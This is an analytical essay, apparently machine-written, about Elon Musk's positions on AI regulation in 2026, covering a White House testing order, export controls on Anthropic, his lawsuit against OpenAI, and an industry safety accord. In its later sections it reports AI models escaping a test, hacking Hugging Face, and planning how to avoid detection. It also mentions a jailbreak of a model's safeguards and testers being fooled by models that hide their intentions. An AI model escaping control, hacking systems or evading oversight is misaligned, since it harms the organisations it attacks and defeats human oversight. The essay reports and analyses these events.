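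Everyone agrees that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had worked with Musk at PayPal, played a part. He had been Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. He had told officials that he could accept the order, but changed his mind and called Trump on Thursday morning without warning the White House staff. He argued that voluntary reviews would become compulsory, slow American companies and give a later president a tool to abuse. Officials answered that 90 days was a maximum, that minor updates wouldn't have to wait, and that the order wouldn't bind later presidents anyway.

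Musk's role is disputed. Three unnamed people say in *Silicon override* that the technology leaders who spoke to Trump, including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, warned him that the vetting system could hold back AI. Semafor's unnamed sources said that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks had persuaded the White House to call off the order, partly by appealing to sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office.

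Musk replied on X, "This is false." He wrote that he still didn't know what was in the order and that "the President only spoke to me after declining to sign". Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg.

| Account | Basis | When Musk spoke to Trump | What Musk did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) | No source given for the timing | Between Wednesday night and Thursday morning | Not stated |
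| *Silicon override* | Three unnamed people for the warning, one of them for the timing | Thursday afternoon, after the decision to postpone | Warned that vetting could inhibit AI development |
| Semafor | Unnamed people | Not stated | Helped persuade the White House |
| Musk | His own post on X | After Trump had declined to sign | Nothing, since he didn't know the contents |

Musk is probably right about the timing. One of the *Post*'s own sources puts his call on Thursday afternoon, after Trump had decided to postpone. Meta's denial is consistent with this. Axios places the call earlier but gives no source for the timing. Later accounts also leave Musk out. The lobbying firm BGR's briefing *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) attributes Trump's change of mind to Sacks alone.

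Some of the reports that blame Musk add no evidence of their own. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names him among the callers, and The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* also puts his call before Thursday afternoon, but both summarise other outlets.

The timing doesn't clear Musk, however. According to the same source in *Silicon override*, Trump talked to both executives and then told White House staff that he was halting the order. Trump may therefore have made two decisions that day, one to postpone the signing and another to shelve the order. Musk's denial covers only the first, so even if it is true, he could have encouraged Trump to drop the order a few hours later.

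His claim that he didn't know what was in the order is harder to judge. xAI wasn't among the companies that Frazier and Rozenshtein list as invited, so perhaps nobody briefed him. But Axios had published details of the draft that week, and he could have objected to government vetting without reading the text. If the *Post*'s three sources were in a position to know what Musk told Trump, his denial is misleading at best. However, officials who had just lost weeks of work had a reason to blame outsiders, while Musk's past statements about extinction gave him a reason to deny involvement.

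The evidence suggests that Sacks stopped the signing, helped by a president who "just hates regulation", according to one of Axios's sources. Musk spoke to Trump by phone that day, but probably too late to affect the ceremony. It is unresolved whether Musk argued against the order, and settling that would require an account from someone who heard the call.

### If Musk told the truth

Even Musk's version is awkward for him, because he has called for AI regulation for years. He spoke to Trump on the day the most important federal proposal for testing AI was in trouble, yet he says he didn't know what was in it. There is no sign that he asked Trump to sign it.

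Two other developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated that they favoured the order's voluntary system, according to Kahn. In 2024 Musk had backed SB 1047, a far stricter bill than the order, while OpenAI had opposed it. Frazier and Rozenshtein describe the draft order as "about as modest" an intervention as the federal government could put on paper.

Musk could also have spoken up without being disloyal to Trump's movement. That same week Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, and more than 60 other Trump supporters asked the president to make testing compulsory. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such rules, 79 per cent of Republican voters wanted the government to test AI models before release. One of Axios's sources dismissed the order as "just something doomers wanted", and Musk is a doomer in the normal sense of the word.

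His silence would make more sense if he thought the order addressed the wrong danger. The proposed tests covered hacking, mainly to fix security holes before criminals or foreign governments found them. That would protect against malicious use, but Musk mostly fears AI that nobody controls. Testing just before release would also have come too late to stop OpenAI's models from escaping two months later.

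But the two dangers overlap, because an AI has to be good at hacking to break out of a laboratory, as xAI itself points out in its safety framework. Government tests of hacking ability would have been some of the most useful evidence available to anyone worried about loss of control. Musk also hasn't made this objection publicly, so there is no good reason to attribute it to him.

### What Trump signed on 2 June

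Trump signed the order in private twelve days later. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change shortened the testing window from 90 days to 30, though some companies had wanted 14.

Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with getting the shorter window and keeping the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it compulsory. It also reports that he and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the sentence ruling out mandatory licences. That sentence was already in the May draft, so if Sacks deserves credit for it, he had secured it before he phoned Trump. The lobbying in May delayed the order by less than two weeks and cut the window by 60 days.

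Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), several agencies had 60 days to set up the system. It works in three steps:

1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a covered frontier model.
2. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
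3. The developer and the government together choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, so the public may wait longer than news reports suggest, since they usually describe the period as ending with the public release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) draws attention to the NSA's role because an intelligence agency, not a civilian regulator, makes the final decision. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether Grok meets the definition.

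A 30-day wait would have been much easier for xAI. On the same assumptions as before, Grok 4.5 would have come out on 7 August, five days before Grok 4.6. Neither version of the order covered biological weapons, which xAI had called its area of highest concern when it tested Grok 4.

*Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes the order as a fundamental change from a hands-off policy. That description seems too strong for a voluntary scheme, but the administration took a far more drastic step ten days later.

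### Export controls on Anthropic

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

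When Rozenshtein (2026) wrote *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the government hadn't published its legal reasoning. He thought the Commerce Department was probably relying on export control law, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in America as an export to that person's country. The department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model.

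Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible but uncertain. Export controls fit a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone who has them can run a copy. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights. They send questions to its servers and get answers back, and export law hasn't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software this way.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Sacks was defending an order that took a product off the market three weeks after he had warned Trump that voluntary testing might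 become licensing in practice.

Lutnick soon relented, first letting a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Recorded Future's *The Shift* reported that Anthropic blocked the jailbreak, the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. *Axios* reported official approval for a wider launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

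### Voluntary in name

Groups across the political spectrum, including the liberal Center for American Progress, say this amounts to licensing. The R Street Institute, which favours free markets, called the action against Fable the very "preclearance regime" that Trump's order had disclaimed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had set up an involuntary approval system. *License to model* (2026), a guide by the law firm HSF Kramer, puts "voluntary" in inverted commas.

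There is still no formal licensing requirement. No statute requires a company to show the government its model, and the export controls came from older law that Trump could have used without the June order. But a company that has seen a competitor lose its two best products overnight will take an official request seriously. An analysis in Lawfare adds that the government can also secure participation by making it a condition of its contracts, which would give it leverage over xAI in particular.

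Musk therefore allied himself with a government that was only partly deregulatory. The administration repealed Biden's reporting rules, attacked state laws and promised never to require licences, but then used more force against a frontier model than Biden ever had. Constantin (2026) reports in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* that AI executives, many of whom had supported Trump in the hope that he would leave them alone, told *Politico* that his improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

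People outside the government also can't check whether it treats companies equally. Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still secret, and in mid-October Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* noted that the public didn't know which models it covered. However, xAI's name is on a public set of safety commitments that six companies made at the White House in late September and that Trump called "morally binding" (Duball, 2026, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

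Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July, the same day it was reported that OpenAI could go ahead with GPT-5.6. There is no public sign that the government had asked xAI to hold it back. One possible explanation is favouritism towards Musk. Another is that the model was not good enough at hacking to cause concern. According to figures xAI published in August, it was worse at hacking than GPT-5.5, which the government had left on the market. xAI's competitors cannot know which explanation is right, because the tests are classified and the framework is unpublished.

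## What Musk said under oath in his case against OpenAI

In a post on X, where a false statement would have had few consequences for him, Musk denied lobbying Trump against the executive order. Three weeks earlier, from 28 to 30 April 2026, he had testified under oath in a federal court in Oakland, California.

Musk gave a lower figure for his contributions to OpenAI under oath than he had on X, where he wrote in 2023 that he had donated $100 million. In court, OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, pressed him about his contributions until the judge told Musk to answer. Musk then said, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million," according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He added that he had also given his reputation and ideas.

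Musk filed the suit in August 2024, after dropping a similar one in a state court, and xAI joined him as a plaintiff. He claimed that OpenAI's leaders had promised to keep it a nonprofit working for humanity, and that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then enriched themselves by turning it into a business with Microsoft's money. He wanted up to $134 billion in damages, the removal of both men, and the reversal of a restructuring that OpenAI completed in October 2025. Shortly before the trial, he asked that any damages go to OpenAI's charity.

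OpenAI replied that it had never promised to stay a nonprofit forever, that Musk's donations came without conditions, and that he had sued too late. In a motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) called him "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader".

The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, rejected that motion in January 2026. Musk had enough evidence to put before a jury, whatever his motives. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes a note that came up in the case: "if three months later we’re doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a for-profit company with a declared social purpose.)

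### What the jury could hear

Musk's lawyers tried to keep out all evidence about Grok, xAI's business practices and its February 2025 attempt to buy OpenAI's assets. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused most of the request. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she called Musk's involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", but she wouldn't allow a "mini-trial" about the company. She also let OpenAI ask about Musk's politics, to the extent that he had tried to use political power against competitors.

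The same order limited the testimony of Musk's expert witness, Stuart Russell, the Berkeley professor who had advised on the pause letter. Russell could describe the risks of misuse and malfunction, and companies' incentives to press on regardless, but he could not give his opinion that the risks could become catastrophic. The judge objected that this opinion relied on other people's estimates of the chance of extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own. She thought such numbers might unfairly prejudice the jury.

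At a hearing earlier that month, OpenAI's lawyer said that Russell had put the risk at 1 to 3 per cent a year for ten years, according to Local News Matters. That adds up to about 10 to 26 per cent over the decade, close to Musk's estimate. Musk also partly borrowed his figure, and it has the same weakness that the judge saw in Russell's material.

On the morning of 30 April, before the jurors came in, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo again argued that they should hear about the risks of AI. He told the judge that "we all could die" because of AI, and that it was "more than a little ironic" to keep the jury from understanding the risks. She replied that it was also ironic that Musk, "despite these risks, is creating a company that is in the exact space", as quoted in TechRadar's *This is a real risk, we all could die*. She added that some people did not want to put the future of humanity in Musk's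 hands.

News reports often quoted the judge's remark without Molo's. The longer exchange in NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) shows that her remark was a retort that used his own word against him. She then said that the court would not get into those issues. A federal court might one day hold a trial on whether AI had damaged humanity, she said, but "that is not this trial".

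Her point is still good, because Molo was arguing that AI might kill everyone, and starting another company mainly addresses monopoly. SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial* reported that Russell told the jury the "winner take all" struggle over AI was itself a threat to humanity. That made things more awkward for Musk, because xAI is one of the companies in that struggle.

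Despite the limits, Musk again mentioned threats to all humanity, and the judge told him, referring to the jurors, "They got it. It's enough," as quoted in SFist's *In OpenAI Trial, Elon Musk Really Wants Jury to Know* (2026).

### Profit as a source of danger

Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all" and would be smarter than any human as soon as the following year. He then blamed the danger on the profit motive, which he had not stressed in his interviews. According to Axios, he saw denying AI to people who wanted to profit from it as the only way to stop it from "killing us all". He said the people building the most advanced AI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns".

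Taken literally, this condemns xAI, a for-profit company that belonged to a rocket maker about to sell shares to the public. The next day, Savitt asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk answered, "Yes."

Musk's admission of "some safety risk" was the most useful thing he said in three days, because it was short, sworn and against his interest. But it is a much weaker claim than the one he had made to his own lawyer. Musk can accept a small added risk if he believes that AI is coming anyway and that xAI will improve it, but not if keeping profit out is the only way to prevent extinction. His decision to build xAI suggests that he believes the weaker claim.

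Musk also told the jury that he had nothing against for-profit AI companies. He objected to turning a nonprofit into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". That is a reasonable complaint about a charity, but a company's models are no more dangerous because it began as one. The best safety argument for his position is that a nonprofit's directors have no financial stake, so they can stop a profitable release. Conversion may weaken that check, which xAI never had.

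Savitt asked why Musk hadn't founded another nonprofit since leaving the board in 2018. Musk replied that OpenAI was supposed to be his nonprofit, "but they stole it" (Ortutay, 2026, *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand*). This explains his anger, but not why he set up xAI for profit. The obvious explanation is that donors won't give enough money to train frontier models. Musk could hardly say so, because that was OpenAI's defence, and Altman testified that only a for-profit structure could raise enough.

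Savitt also questioned Musk's account of meeting Barack Obama in 2015. Musk said that he "just wanted to warn him about AI", and Savitt asked whether anyone else had ever described the meeting that way. Musk's fear of AI was already on record by then, because he had made his remark about summoning the demon in 2014, before he helped to found any AI company.

### Grok's training and OpenAI's models

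Although the judge had allowed xAI to be discussed at the trial, Savitt asked little about its safety record in Musk's first two days on the stand. Axios noted that nobody had yet brought up Grok's racist posts or sexualised images. Musk avoided saying much about xAI's for-profit status because SpaceX was in the quiet period before a share sale, when securities rules restrict what a company can say.

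Savitt suggested that xAI had trained Grok on racist and sexist material. Musk answered that reading such things "doesn't mean you'll become racist or sexist". Nine months earlier, after Grok called itself MechaHitler, he had proposed retraining it on data without anything that might contaminate its thinking. That plan was necessary only if such material could harm a model, in which case his answer to Savitt was inadequate.

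On 30 April an OpenAI lawyer asked whether xAI had ever "distilled" OpenAI's technology. Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers, which lets a company benefit from work a competitor paid for. TechRound, citing *The New York Times*, reports that Musk first said AI companies generally distil each other's models, and then that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its own models. He later said that using other AIs "to validate your AI" was standard practice.

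The extent of the copying is unclear, because checking a model against a competitor's is different from training on the competitor's answers. Any such training is awkward for Musk's theory of safety, because he has said for years that other companies teach their models to lie. A model can pick up habits from the answers it learns from, so xAI risked giving Grok the fault Musk founded the company to avoid. The risk would be small if xAI used only solutions to mathematics or programming problems, which leave little room for political bias.

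### Who would have controlled OpenAI

Savitt tried to show that Musk wanted the profits and the control for himself, but he didn't dispute that AI is dangerous. Axios summarized him as suggesting that Musk's safety concerns sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel".

In 2017 Musk and OpenAI's other founders discussed a for-profit subsidiary in which he would have held a majority interest. He would have appointed four of its 12 directors, while Altman, Brockman and the researcher Ilya Sutskever would have had one seat each. Musk told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as more investors came in.

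The plan collapsed that September, after Brockman and Sutskever set out their worries in a joint email. Musk replied, "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He said he would provide no more money until they firmly committed to staying. The next day, Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit", according to The Ringer (2026).

Both sides could use these emails. Musk had demanded a nonprofit in writing and Altman had endorsed it, so Musk had some reason to feel betrayed later. But he made that demand only after the others had objected to a for-profit company in which he would have held the majority. Musk said they had gone back on an agreement because they wanted to own as much of the company as possible.

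The defendants' testimony was harsher. Brockman recalled Musk saying that people "needed to know he was in charge". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reported Altman's testimony that Musk had sought a controlling stake or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his control to pass to his children after his death. Both men stood to lose their jobs if Musk won, so their memories of private conversations deserve some scepticism. Musk himself discussed the proposed majority stake on the stand, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on their word.

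If Musk had believed in 2017 that profit would make AI deadly, he should have rejected the subsidiary no matter who owned it. His willingness to run it fits better with his fear that Google would develop advanced AI first, since he could see a for-profit company under his own control as protection. It fits equally well with wanting to own the most valuable company in the field. Altman's claim about Musk's children, if confirmed, would help to separate the two motives, because a founder can argue that he is unusually careful with AI but can't know that his heirs will be.

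Savitt also asked about Musk's recruiting. While on OpenAI's board, Musk helped Tesla hire Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI scientist. He also told a Neuralink executive that he had "no problem" with the company approaching OpenAI's staff. Musk answered that "it's a free world". That is true, but he was helping his own companies take people from an organization he has always described as humanity's counterweight to Google.

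### A verdict about dates

Judge Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that the case depended on "who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Michigan Public (2026).

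OpenAI's defence was that any harm to Musk had happened before certain dates, which The American Bazaar gives as 5 August 2021 for the first count (three years to the day before he filed the federal suit) and 5 August 2022 for the second. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken a promise. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the jury also did not reach OpenAI's argument that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had hired away its employees to create a competitor.

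Musk's delay in suing is some evidence about his motives. In March 2019 Altman sent him a draft press release announcing OpenAI's for-profit arm. According to OpenAI's motion, Musk responded by asking Altman to say explicitly that Musk had no financial interest in it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. Musk first sued in February 2024. He told the court that he concluded only in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture, and he founded xAI that same year.

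Musk waited five years to sue, which is a long time if he thought a profit-seeking OpenAI might kill everyone. The delay makes more sense if he began to object only once he had a competing company. But OpenAI was a much smaller business in 2019, and its for-profit arm may have looked harmless until ChatGPT made it enormously valuable. The jury's finding about dates doesn't show which explanation is right.

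Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested he would face an uphill battle. His stated reason for appealing concerned donors rather than the danger of AI. Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quoted him as saying that a precedent for looting charities would be "incredibly destructive to charitable giving in America".

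The verdict doesn't show whether Musk sued out of sincere concern or only to hurt a competitor, and a win for him wouldn't have shown it either. Removing Altman and undoing the restructuring would have satisfied someone who feared a profit-seeking OpenAI, but it would also have crippled one of xAI's main competitors shortly before SpaceX sold its shares. His request that any damages go to OpenAI's charity is evidence only that he wasn't suing for the money.

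## Musk's support for a slowdown in September 2026

On 12 September 2026, less than four months after Musk lost his case against OpenAI, he and Sam Altman both publicly endorsed an essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who wanted AI companies to slow down. xAI had no model for a pause to hold back when Musk signed the pause letter in 2023, but by September 2026 Grok was close to the frontier, and a real slowdown would have set the company back. Within two days, Musk said that he had agreed with Amodei about the danger but not about the plan.

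### What led to the essay

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face. Other disclosures followed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four cases in which Anthropic's models got onto the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

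Employees of AI laboratories were also speaking out. In July, 1,134 of them signed a letter asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. Then Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused the laboratories of developing superintelligence too fast. According to Phoenix, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that he personally put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Musk had given Ted Cruz a similar estimate 18 months earlier.

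Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He asked for three things:

1. Every frontier company should give outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. They would check its training methods as well as its finished models, and report incidents.
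2. Companies in democratic countries should agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes that difficult.
3. Democratic governments should try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for its competitors. Amodei stressed that he wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He also wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

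In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf's point is the reverse of the complaint about Musk in 2023, because a slowdown for everyone tends to keep companies in their current order. Musk would therefore have given up more than Amodei.

### "Dario is right"

Musk reposted the essay within hours and added, "Dario is right." Altman wrote that he agreed about pacing frontier AI development and that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) called it a rare moment of public agreement between the three competitors.

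Two days later, at the All-In Summit, a Los Angeles conference linked to the *All-In* podcast, an interviewer asked Musk whether he had meant that Amodei was right about the harm or about the regulation. According to a Chinese-language transcript from the financial news site Wallstreetcn, Musk replied that he had perhaps said too much, and that his later clarification on X had received far less attention. He said he had meant that AI was now very dangerous, and that the danger might grow exponentially unless companies got better at safety.

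Many reports missed this. On 16 September, Huamani (2026) still wrote in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* that Musk "backed the idea of a slowdown". A day later, Grech (2026) complained in *Dario Is Right* that neither Musk nor Altman had defended the position they had endorsed. This was too generous to Musk, who had already told an audience that the position wasn't his.

Even so, he sounded much more worried than he had in July. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) noted that he had recorded his cheerful interview with *The Economist* the day before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. In September he told the summit that the agents had spent a week on the attack before OpenAI noticed, and had planned how to avoid detection. He concluded that any sufficiently intelligent model seems to try to escape its restrictions.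 xAI's safety framework, revised in June, had described such an escape as "speculation".

The interviewer asked how the world would get from hacking to everyone being dead. Musk answered that an AI might take control of military systems and launch a weapon. When the interviewer objected that those systems are not connected to the internet, Musk said they presumably still get software updates.

This was one of the few times he had described an actual route to extinction. It is awkward for xAI, which supplies Grok to the Pentagon on terms that Anthropic had refused. Selling the military a chatbot doesn't put the chatbot in charge of missiles, but someone who feared this route would want strict limits on what the military could connect it to.

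### How rivals would test one another

Musk proposed to the summit that xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies test each other's models before release, according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). He described this as "competitors grading your homework and raising the alarm", instead of each company grading its own.

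The developer would open its unreleased model to competitors through an API, which lets their software send the model questions and receive its answers. Each competitor would run its own safety tests, checking, for example, whether the model would help with biological or nuclear weapons or deliberately deceive people. In July Musk had suggested allowing a week or two for this.

He compared the process to proofreading, since writers stop noticing their own mistakes. He also worried that developers train models to do well on particular tests without making them any safer. Both points are sound, and several sets of tests can catch much more than one. If eight companies' tests each had an independent 30 per cent chance of finding a certain fault, the chance that at least one would find it would be about 94 per cent (1 − 0.7^8). The real gain would be smaller, because the companies use similar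 methods and a model that hid its intentions well might fool them all.

If nine companies took part and each released a model every month, as Musk had promised xAI would, each company would have to test eight competitors' models a month. At two weeks per model, it would be testing about four at any given time while finishing one of its own.

Under this plan, competitors could warn of a problem, but the developer would decide how to respond, and no one else could stop a release. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Musk said in July that the government should step in only if a company reported a problem and the developer wasn't working to fix it.

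Musk's plan would produce more disputes like the one in June over the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, which ended when the government forced the model off the market. The plan would therefore need somebody with the authority and expertise to settle them.

Companies might also abuse the access. A competitor could train its own model on the answers. Musk had testified in April that xAI had partly done this with OpenAI's technology. He told the summit that the logs would expose anyone who tried. They probably would, because this kind of copying takes a great many answers. But the logs wouldn't stop a competitor from learning how good the new model was and timing its own launch accordingly.

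The developer could also use the logs to see every question its competitors had asked, then train its next model to pass their tests. Musk's suggestion that companies publish their testing tools would make this even easier. A dishonest developer could submit a version with stricter safeguards than the one it planned to sell. Competitors would have to repeat some tests after the release to catch that.

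Musk argues that competitors have an incentive to keep each other honest. They also have an incentive to exaggerate a rival's faults if that would delay its launch. Or they might all hold back criticism, because each will soon need the others' approval.

Chinese participation would be the hardest part to arrange. Musk is right that tests confined to American companies would miss some of the most capable models. But in June the US government had stopped all foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and it seems very unlikely to let Chinese companies examine the next ones before Americans could buy them. *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that experts thought Trump and Xi Jinping were unlikely to reach a sweeping deal on AI when they met later in September. The two countries did agree to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, which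 is useful but far less than Musk wanted.

### The comparison with film ratings

Musk's model for this was the American film industry. He said Hollywood had faced pressure for government censorship and set up its own ratings, which reduced the need for the state to intervene. SmokingJoe's (2026) forum summary of the recording, *Elon Musk & Gwynne Shotwell on AI Risks and Peer Review*, also mentions the comparison.

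But a board run by the studios' trade association rates films, rather than the studios rating each other's. That arrangement is closer to a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could hire people with the understanding of the technology that Musk says governments lack, without showing any company's unreleased model to a competitor.

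Films are also much easier to judge than AI models. Anyone who watches a film to the end has seen everything in it, while a model can behave well for two weeks of testing and badly afterwards. A wrong rating means that some children see a film they shouldn't, a harm small enough that Hollywood could learn from its mistakes, but a mistake about a model that can help make a biological weapon might kill a great many people.

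### A remedy for a different danger

Musk's plan addresses the risk of malicious use reasonably well. Strangers can misuse a model only once they have access to it, and a competitor with API access can test the same tricks they would use.

Musk's plan for peer testing would have done little about the incident he used to argue for it. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal test, and competitors would have seen them only later, when OpenAI was ready to release them. The evaluators Amodei wanted would have been inside the company at the time and would have had some chance of noticing. Musk had already proposed peer testing in July, before he knew about the incident, and he kept the proposal in September even though he now described the danger differently, which helps explain the mismatch.

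Musk said the companies could begin the slowdown at once, without a meeting of the United Nations, and he didn't ask for a law. He did say that more regulation might be necessary over time and that Congress might eventually create a regulator. Two weeks earlier he had told a G20 meeting in North Carolina that new technology should be "default legal", and that heavy regulation slows innovation and favours established companies over start-ups, according to *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion Humanoid Robots*, another of SmokingJoe's summaries (2026).

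There is a fair argument for starting with a voluntary measure, since legislation takes years and xAI alone released three models between July and the end of September. But Musk had supported a binding law, SB 1047, in 2024, and he was now asking only for a voluntary measure even though he thought the danger had grown.

### Trump's answer

Trump rejected the slowdown on 13 September, telling reporters at his resort in Ireland that "whoever wins with AI wins" and that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the idea a "sick conspiracy" and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

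Musk clarified his views at the summit on the day of that second outburst. The timing suggests he may have been retreating, but he said he had already tried to clarify his views on X, and his remarks to the G20 show that he disliked heavy regulation before Amodei published anything. Others in the industry held similar views. Mark Zuckerberg said each laboratory should make its own models safe, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said no new laws were needed.

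### The accord of 29 September

Just over two weeks later Musk sat at Trump's left at a White House lunch and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The other signatories were Trump, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Mascellino describes four layers of protection that companies building frontier models should have:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways
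- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, similar to the regular calls Musk had proposed in July. The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it applies to the kind of incident that peer testing would miss. But it contains no provision for slowing down, and the outside auditor judges the company's controls, not whether a particular model should be released.

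The accord also creates no new legal requirements. The published accounts mention no deadline for hiring the auditor and no penalty for failing to hire one. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text says it may make sense to turn the measures into law over time. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) found in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. They quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing".

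*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Musk could sign the accord without giving up any of his positions, since it is voluntary, leaves the government out and lets everyone keep racing.

The accord would mean more change for xAI than it may seem to. The company has shown little sign of having a safety team, so the accord's second layer may require new staff. Using a named auditor would also be a change, since xAI has often left its outside testers anonymous.

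The board committee is the most doubtful part. xAI belongs to SpaceX, so SpaceX's directors would presumably make up the committee. Musk holds a majority of the votes and could probably replace a director who tried to delay a launch, so the committee could still depend on him even if it were independent of the managers it oversees.

### What the companies did next

Anthropic went furthest. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, said that embedded evaluators had begun working with the company. It also proposed principles for a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how far AI could improve itself without human involvement.

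OpenAI's record was mixed. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, and the next day Altman said that pacing "includes sometimes not training a model". He also delayed selling shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". Yet on the day of the accord OpenAI announced many products designed to make AI more independent. The same day, *The New York Times* reported that its executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

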